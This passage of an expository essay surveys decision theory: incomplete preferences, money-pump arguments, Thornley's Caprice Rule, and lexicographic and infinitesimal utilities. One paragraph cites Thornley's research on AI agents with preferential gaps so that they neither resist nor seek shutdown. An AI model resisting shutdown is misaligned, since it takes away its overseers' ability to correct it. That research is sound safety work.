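The midpoints rank A higher without the background and B higher with it, although the difference between A and B under each distribution is the same in both cases. Vinding replies that the reversal may be acceptable because it happens only where the maximality rule gives no ranking. This reply is hard to accept if the measure is supposed to show which act has better consequences, since each act makes the same difference with or without the background.

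One could instead take the midpoint of the differences, which the background cannot affect. Clifton notes that this can produce cycles. For example, three acts might be worth (1, 2, −3), (−2, 3, −1) and (0, 0, 0) under three distributions. The differences between the first act and the second are 3, −1 and −2, with a midpoint of 0.5, so the first beats the second. By the same calculation, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by 0.5.

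Kuutti Lappalainen, another entrant, raises the more basic objection that a distribution's distance from the middle of the credal set carries no information, since the distribution is in the set only because the evidence does not exclude it. Vinding doubts that plausibility stops so sharply at the set's boundary. If he is right, the altruist's beliefs have more structure than a credal set can represent, and she should use that structure to compare her options. DiGiovanni worries that even the midpoints would be too vague to compare.

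The other runner-up, who wrote as Impartial Partially, defends a version of bracketing, the idea that we should set aside the consequences we are clueless about. On this version, one act is preferable to another if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone, leaving aside people for whom the comparison is unclear. DiGiovanni finds the reasoning attractive but doubts it would guide many choices. A donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the balance between them is again unclear.

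### Committees and money pumps

Incomplete preferences might also leave the agent open to a money pump, much as intransitive ones do. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as requiring that the agent know in advance what decisions she faces. In the usual argument against incomplete preferences, the agent holds A and can exchange it for B. She has no preference between them, so she may make the exchange. She may then exchange B for A−, since she has no preference between those either. She ends up with A− when she could have kept A, which is better on both valuations.

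Wentworth originally answered that she need not make either exchange. He describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. In this case, one subagent uses the optimistic valuation and the other uses the pessimistic one. The committee makes an exchange only if no subagent loses and at least one gains, so it keeps whichever of A and B it starts with.

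His real-world example is a financial market. Each trader rejects exchanges that would make him worse off, so nobody can drain money from the market as a whole. But the market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and no single utility function describes that behaviour.

### Completing preferences by agreement

Wentworth later changed his mind. In 2023 he and David Lorell developed an argument from the AI researcher Nate Soares that such a committee would gain by completing its preferences. In their example, they share a pizza and can sometimes swap it for one with a different topping. Both like cheese least. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a committee they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of those two.

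Suppose Wentworth and Lorell start with cheese and are equally likely to get either of two sequences of offers. In the first, they can switch to mushroom and then to anchovy. In the second, they can switch to anchovy and then to pepperoni. Wentworth vetoes the switch from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes the switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so they have an even chance of ending up with mushroom or anchovy.

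If they agree beforehand to give up these two vetoes, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. The chance of anchovy is the same as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The agreement also completes their preferences, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

The terms may have to involve chance. If the sequence that ends with pepperoni is twice as likely as the other, giving up both vetoes lowers the chance of anchovy from 2/3 to 1/3, which Lorell may not accept. But if Lorell gives up his veto only with probability 1/2, the chance of anchovy stays at 2/3, and the 1/3 chance of mushroom again becomes a 1/3 chance of pepperoni.

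Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an improvement is available whenever a committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. If no three options fit this pattern, one can treat every missing preference as indifference, and an ordinary utility function represents the committee. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. The argument assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this second assumption is inconsistent.

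### Choosing between whole plans

Thornley objects that the committee's losses come from its veto rule, not its incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent can exchange A for B and then B for A+. The committee refuses B and keeps A, although A+ is better on both valuations. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this with what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any plan if another available plan is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one, then chooses freely among the remaining plans.

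In this case the rule excludes keeping A, because the agent can get A+. In the money pump it excludes ending with A−, because the agent can keep A. The agent's preferences are still incomplete, since it may choose either A or B when those are the only options.

Wentworth replied that real agents do not know which offers they will get. Thornley answers by treating a plan as a lottery over its results. Suppose the agent has only a 1/2 chance of being able to exchange B for A+, and would make the exchange if it could. Accepting B is then worth 0.5 · 6 + 0.5 · 2 = 4 on the optimistic valuation and 0.5 · (−2) + 0.5 · (−1) = −1.5 on the pessimistic one. A is worth 5 and −3, so neither choice is better on both. If the agent keeps A when the offer of A+ would have come, it has missed an improvement only in the sense that someone who buys no lottery ticket may miss a prize.

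A designer could still have a reason to complete the preferences of an agent that cannot look ahead. But even this depends on the offers. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. It is equally likely to face a situation where choosing B would have led to A+ and one where choosing A would have led to an improved version of B. Its chance of missing an improvement is

0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5,

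whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B in advance does not help. Commitment reduces that chance only if one situation is more likely than the other.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley claims more broadly that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue a strategy that is worse by their own preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show this, because it assumes completeness.

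Thornley is interested in the question partly because he hopes to design AI agents that neither resist shutdown nor seek it. An agent with complete preferences is neutral in this way only if it values an early shutdown and a late one exactly equally, so any small benefit from staying on would make it prefer the late one. An agent with a gap in its preferences between the two would still have no preference after small changes to either. Thornley admits that such an agent might have no reason to preserve the gap, since filling it would never lead the agent to a choice it now disprefers. An agent that uses the Caprice Rule may also lose its gaps gradually, as its past choices limit its later ones, though he thinks this could take a very long time.

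An agent that follows the Caprice Rule has to remember what it has turned down. If it gave up A for B, it must refuse to exchange B for A−, while an agent that has never had A may accept the same exchange. The rule therefore violates separability, the principle that what an agent should choose at any point depends only on what can still happen. DiGiovanni notes that the money pump against incomplete preferences assumes separability, which he finds much less plausible than his own normative premise. An agent that forgets what it has turned down can fall back on the committee's veto, which protects it from ending up with A− but will sometimes prevent it from getting A+.

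## Values that do not fit on the real line

An agent's preferences can be complete, meaning that she can compare every pair of options, and still have no real-valued utility function. This happens when she gives one concern absolute priority over another, so that no amount of the second makes up for the slightest loss of the first. Such preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. Economists call them lexicographic because a dictionary likewise orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

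### An order with too many gaps

The standard example comes from the economist Gérard Debreu. Each option is a pair of real numbers (r, s). The agent prefers the option with the higher r, and looks at s only if the two options have the same r. She therefore ranks (2, 0) above (1, 1000), and (1, 1000) above (1, 999). Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof that no real-valued function u represents this ranking:

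1. For every real number r, the agent prefers (r, 2) to (r, 1), so u(r, 2) is greater than u(r, 1). These two values are the ends of an interval on the real line.
2. If r′ is greater than r, she prefers (r′, 1) to (r, 2), so the interval for r′ lies entirely above the interval for r. No two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Choosing one from each interval gives every real number r a different fraction.
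4. There are more real numbers than fractions, because one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the real numbers. So u cannot exist.

The proof depends on r taking uncountably many values. If the options can be put in a list, even an infinite one, every complete and transitive ranking of them has a real-valued function that represents it. Dean takes the options one at a time and gives each a number that puts it in the right place among those already numbered, which is always possible because another real number lies between any two. For example, if r and s are whole numbers and s is not negative, the function r + s/(s + 1) represents the lexicographic order. But an agent who ranks lotteries faces a continuous range of probabilities, so Debreu's problem can arise with as few as three outcomes.

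### Ruin first, gains second

Suppose a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant wants above all to minimise the chance of a meltdown. He considers the ordinary gains from cheap electricity only if two sites are equally safe.

| Site | Chance of a meltdown | Gain if there is no meltdown | Two-component value |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.001 | 10 | (−0.001, 9.99) |
| South | 0.001 | 6 | (−0.001, 5.994) |
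| East | 0.002 | 100 | (−0.002, 99.8) |

He prefers North to South and South to East, and would still put East last if its gain were a million.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* states the key assumption as an axiom called Safety First: any lottery with a positive chance of the ruinous outcome is worse than every lottery with none. The planner's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence, but violate continuity. He prefers a certain gain of 10 to a certain gain of 6, and either gain to a certain meltdown. Continuity requires some mixture of the gain of 10 and the meltdown to be exactly as good as the gain of 6. But a mixture with any chance of a meltdown is worse than the gain of 6, and a mixture with no chance of one is simply the gain of 10, which is better.

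These three outcomes also reproduce Debreu's problem. For every probability of a meltdown below 1, the lottery that otherwise yields 10 is better than the one that otherwise yields 6, and both are worse than any lottery with a lower probability of a meltdown. So no real-valued function, whether an expected utility or not, represents his ranking of lotteries.

Pairs of real numbers can represent these preferences, however, with (−1, 0) for a meltdown and (0, g) for a gain of g without a meltdown. Each component of a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of that component over the outcomes, as in the table. The planner compares the first components, and then the second if the first are equal. In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved more generally that, with finitely many outcomes, preferences that satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity can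 be represented by expected utilities that are lists of real numbers, compared in this way.

Preferences leave more freedom in choosing this representation than in choosing an ordinary utility function. Besides rescaling each component, one can add any multiple of the first component to the second without changing the preferences represented, because the second matters only when the first components are equal. A meltdown could therefore have the value (−1, 50) instead of (−1, 0), so the planner's preferences do not determine how much ordinary gain or loss to assign to a meltdown.

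We cannot keep a single number by giving a meltdown the value minus infinity, as *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) explains. Suppose a doctor has to choose between three drugs that have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. If death is worth minus infinity, so is each drug, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest one. With two components, the drugs are worth (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the third is best.

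A large finite penalty works better. If a meltdown is worth −100,000, the planner's three sites have expected utilities of about −90, −94 and −100, which gives the right order. Any penalty above 93,806 would do. But no finite penalty works for every possible choice, because a large enough gain, or a small enough difference in risk, would reverse the order. A designer can choose a suitable penalty only if they know all the options in advance.

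*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also applies the two-component value to histories. Suppose a year brings a gain of 5, and the planner values the future after it at (−0.1, 20). If he doesn't discount the future, the whole is worth

(−0.1, 0.9 · 5 + 20) = (−0.1, 24.5).

The first year's gain counts for only 4.5 because there is a 0.1 chance that a later meltdown will cancel it. The paper proves that finite problems with lexicographic values have a policy that is best from every starting state if the future counts for less than the present in every component. The planner's values don't meet this condition, because he considers a meltdown in a thousand years as bad as one tomorrow.

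### Infinitesimal values

A single number can replace the two components if it does not have to be real. An infinitesimal ε is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings* (Rizza, 2015) shows that the function u(r, s) = r + εs represents Debreu's ranking. Any difference in r is a real number and outweighs the infinitesimal difference in εs, so s matters only when two options have the same r.

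Rizza shows that infinite and infinitesimal numbers exist by taking all the true statements of arithmetic about the real numbers and adding a new symbol c, with the requirement, for each real number r, that c be greater than r. Any finite number of these requirements can be met in the real numbers by making c large enough. The compactness theorem of logic then implies that some larger number system meets them all. In that system, 1/c is a positive infinitesimal, and addition, multiplication and order obey their usual laws.

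With infinitesimals, North is worth −0.001 + 9.99ε to the planner. He will always take a larger gain if the risk stays the same, but he won't accept any real-valued increase in risk for it, even if the gain is multiplied by any finite number. Multiplying everything by c = 1/ε makes North worth −0.001c + 9.99, so gains are now ordinary numbers and a meltdown is infinitely bad. The planner can still tell a smaller risk from a larger one because 0.001c is smaller than 0.002c, whereas any positive multiple of minus infinity is minus infinity.

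Smith prefers to say that a headache matters only once one has taken appropriate precautions against death, rather than that death is infinitely worse. This may better explain why someone makes a choice, but we cannot tell from the choices alone whether ruin is infinitely bad or gains are infinitely small.

Probabilities can be infinitesimal too. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* describes agents who consider some events infinitely less likely than others but not impossible. If one act is never worse than another and is better only in such an event, the agent prefers the first act. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who gives the event probability zero would be indifferent.

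### Coherence without real prices

Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove a much more general result in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*. They build on the work of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who required an agent to have a real-valued fair price for every gamble. He called the agent's prices coherent if no finite set of exchanges she accepts would leave her worse off by at least some fixed amount in every state.

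Pedersen and Alexander drop the prices and start from preferences over gambles, which assign a real-valued payoff to every state. Suppose the agent makes finitely many exchanges, each on any scale, in which she receives a gamble she weakly prefers to the one she gives up. Her preferences are incoherent if, in total, she gives up at least as much as she receives in every state, and one of two further conditions holds:

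- She would refuse to reverse one of the exchanges.
- What she gives up is better than what she receives by a chosen standard of dominance.

De Finetti's standard requires a gamble to pay more by some fixed amount in every state. A more demanding theory can count a gamble as better if it never pays less and pays more in at least one state. The first condition rules out a cycle of strict preferences, because an agent who trades three gambles in a circle ends up where she began, yet she would refuse to reverse the trades.

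Any coherent preferences can be extended to a larger collection of gambles without becoming incoherent. Suppose the preferences are also complete and transitive, and the collection contains every constant gamble and every sum and multiple of its members. Then the preferences are coherent if and only if they can be represented by an expectation whose values lie in an ordered field (a number system with the usual rules for arithmetic and order) that contains the real numbers. The Archimedean axiom is not needed.

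Real numbers may not be enough to represent an agent's values. Suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle, and a bet pays 1 if it stops at one particular point and nothing otherwise. Under the more demanding standard, this bet is better than nothing. If the agent regards all points alike, every such bet has the same value. That value cannot be 1/1,000, because 1,001 bets on different points would then be worth more than 1, although together they never pay more than 1. The same argument rules out every positive real number, so each bet's value must be infinitesimal.

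The values in Pedersen and Alexander's fields are formal power series such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε². They add and multiply like polynomials, so (1 + ε)(1 − ε) = 1 − ε². The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power of ε where they differ. Thus 3 + 2ε is greater than 3 + ε + 1,000ε², because 2ε is greater than ε and the ε² term is too small to make up the difference. A series can have infinitely many terms, and the powers need not be whole numbers, but any collection of powers in it must have a lowest member so that two different series always have a first difference.

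The construction first treats two gambles as one if the agent is indifferent between them. It then sorts the gambles' values by order of magnitude. Two values have the same order of magnitude if some finite multiple of each exceeds the other. Each order of magnitude gets its own power of ε, and a certain payoff of 1 has the value ε⁰ = 1. If there is only one order of magnitude, the values are ordinary real numbers. A gamble that is better than every certain payoff might have the value ε⁻¹. Adding 1 to its payoff in every state would still improve it, so unbounded utilities need not make all such gambles equal.

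The theorem assumes that the payoffs already lie on a real utility scale. In the spinner example, the infinitesimal comes from the agent's beliefs about where the spinner will stop, not from an outcome she values infinitely little. Pedersen and Alexander say that routine arguments extend the result to the theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. Even then, the theorem shows only that suitable values exist, not that an agent should give any outcome an infinite or infinitesimal value.

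### A group built from preferences

Pedersen and Alexander construct a number system large enough for the agent's preferences. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) instead derives an algebraic structure, called the ledger group, from a preference order before choosing any numbers.

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff (C) to Bangkok (B) and Bangkok to Amsterdam (A). The construction begins with formal sums of these options, such as 2[C] − [B], which are like entries in an inventory. [B] − [A] represents exchanging Amsterdam for Bangkok. Any exchange for an option she weakly prefers counts as favourable, and so does any sum of favourable exchanges. The construction treats two formal sums as equal if exchanging either for the other is favourable. It also sets to zero any element that becomes zero when added to itself some number of times. The result is a group, meaning that one can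 add and subtract its elements, and the favourable exchanges give it a partial order.

Aryal proves that if u assigns the options values in any ordered group and never gives a less preferred option a higher value, then exactly one additive map from the ledger group produces u and gives every favourable exchange a value of at least zero. For example, if u(A) = 0, u(B) = 3 and u(C) = 4, the map gives 2[C] − [B] the value 8 − 3 = 5. The values can be real numbers, lists of numbers compared lexicographically, or numbers with infinitesimal parts. For incomplete preferences, the real-valued maps give a multi-utility representation.

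The ledger group does not record how strongly the traveller prefers one city to another. The difference between the exchanges [B] − [A] and [C] − [B] is neither favourable nor unfavourable, so Bangkok's value can be halfway or three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. One still needs lotteries to determine where it lies. The theorem also lets u give the same value to options that she ranks differently, and u can even be constant.

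For Debreu's pairs, the function r respects the order in Aryal's weak sense but does not reflect any preference that depends on s. Aryal mistakenly includes functions such as r + s among those that respect the order. The agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 2), but r + s is 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. A function αr + βs with real coefficients respects the order in this sense exactly when β = 0 and α ≥ 0. The function r + εs preserves every strict preference, but its values are not real.

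### The case for staying with real numbers

In *VNM expected utility theory*, Academian (2010) argues that giving up the Archimedean axiom makes little practical difference. Someone might always choose green socks over red ones, other things being equal, yet refuse to give up any chance of immortality to get green ones. Academian calls a preference strong in a given context if it is comparable in some finite ratio to the strongest preferences there, meaning that the agent would give up some positive probability of what matters most to her to satisfy it. The preference for green socks is therefore weak when immortality is at stake.

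A real-valued utility function, the first component of Hausner's list, can represent all the strong preferences. It is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If two options have the same utility, the agent may be indifferent between them or have only a weak preference for one. The function captures every preference that she would reveal by accepting some positive difference in the probability of a more important outcome.

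The remaining preferences affect her choice only when the first components are exactly equal. The planner's risks at North and South may look equal only because he has rounded them. If better estimates are 0.00101 for North and 0.00099 for South, he should choose South despite its smaller gain. Academian thinks that an agent with lexicographic preferences should usually keep investigating her main concern instead of turning to the second one. An exception might be someone choosing between two sock auctions that are about to close, with no time to work out which colour is better for her chances of immortality. One commenter on *VNM expected utility theory* concludes that secondary preferences "may as well not exist".

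Exact ties are common when a choice has no bearing on the main concern, but the agent can then break them with a second real-valued function for the smaller context of socks and ice cream. The argument requires a strongest level of preference. If every concern were infinitely less important than some other, with values such as ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on, no preference would be strong and there would be no first component. This cannot happen with finitely many outcomes.

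Because ties are rare, there is also reason to doubt that people have lexicographic preferences. Driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend carries a small risk of death, which Smith puts at 0.00000001, and so does crossing a road for ten dollars. If avoiding death had absolute priority, nobody should do either, but most people would.

One remedy is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, say 1 in 50 million. But then the way one describes outcomes can change the decision. In a version of Smith's example, a pile of 100 million painkillers contains ten poisoned pills. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10 million, which is above the threshold. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and one can ignore all ten. Expected utility does not depend on how finely one divides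 the outcomes, whether the utilities are real or lexicographic. Smith proposes judging which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

### Whether hidden outcomes make a difference

The planner violates the Archimedean axiom even though he can describe every outcome. The patient choosing between two drugs could not describe one of the possible effects, yet she could still give it a real value such as −0.74. Unawareness makes it hard to list the outcomes in advance, and it may leave an agent without a preference between some options. But it gives her a reason to abandon real values only if she also believes that some hidden outcome may be so extreme that no ordinary gain could compensate for even a small chance of it. Grant and Quiggin's model of unfavourable surprises assumes such a belief.

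That belief needs its own defence. Larry Temkin argued that anyone who accepts risks of small losses in exchange for chances of small improvements must also accept risks of huge losses for them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, find a flaw in his argument but show that a better proof is possible if preferences are transitive and equally good options can be substituted for each other. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion for an agent who wants to maximise a continuous quantity such as lifetime income.

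Accepting small risks can commit an agent to accepting large ones. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate a comfortable income from a ruinous one, and at every level in between, the agent is indifferent between staying there and taking an even chance of moving one step up or down. If she also satisfies independence, combining these gambles shows that she must be indifferent between being one step below the top and a gamble with a 999/1,000 chance of the top and a 1/1,000 chance of ruin. She would therefore accept any smaller risk of ruin to gain that last step.

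To avoid this conclusion, she has to find a step where no chance of moving up would compensate for even the smallest risk of moving down. Such a threshold is more plausible for a reactor meltdown, which either happens or doesn't, than for a gradual loss of income. Being unable to describe an outcome gives her no reason to think it lies beyond a threshold.

An agent's preferences can be incomplete and also give some differences absolute priority over others. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a representation theorem for preferences that are continuous within one set of options and give absolute priority to differences outside it. The theorem has one version for complete preferences and another for incomplete ones.

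Absolute priorities can be harder to act on when probabilities are not known exactly. Suppose the planner knows only that the chance of a meltdown at each of North and East is between 0.001 and 0.002. If he gives a meltdown the real value −10,000, North is worth at most −0.01 and East at least 79.8, so he can choose East without better estimates. If he instead gives avoiding a meltdown absolute priority, he cannot rank North and East, however much their gains differ, because some probabilities in the range make North safer and others make East safer.
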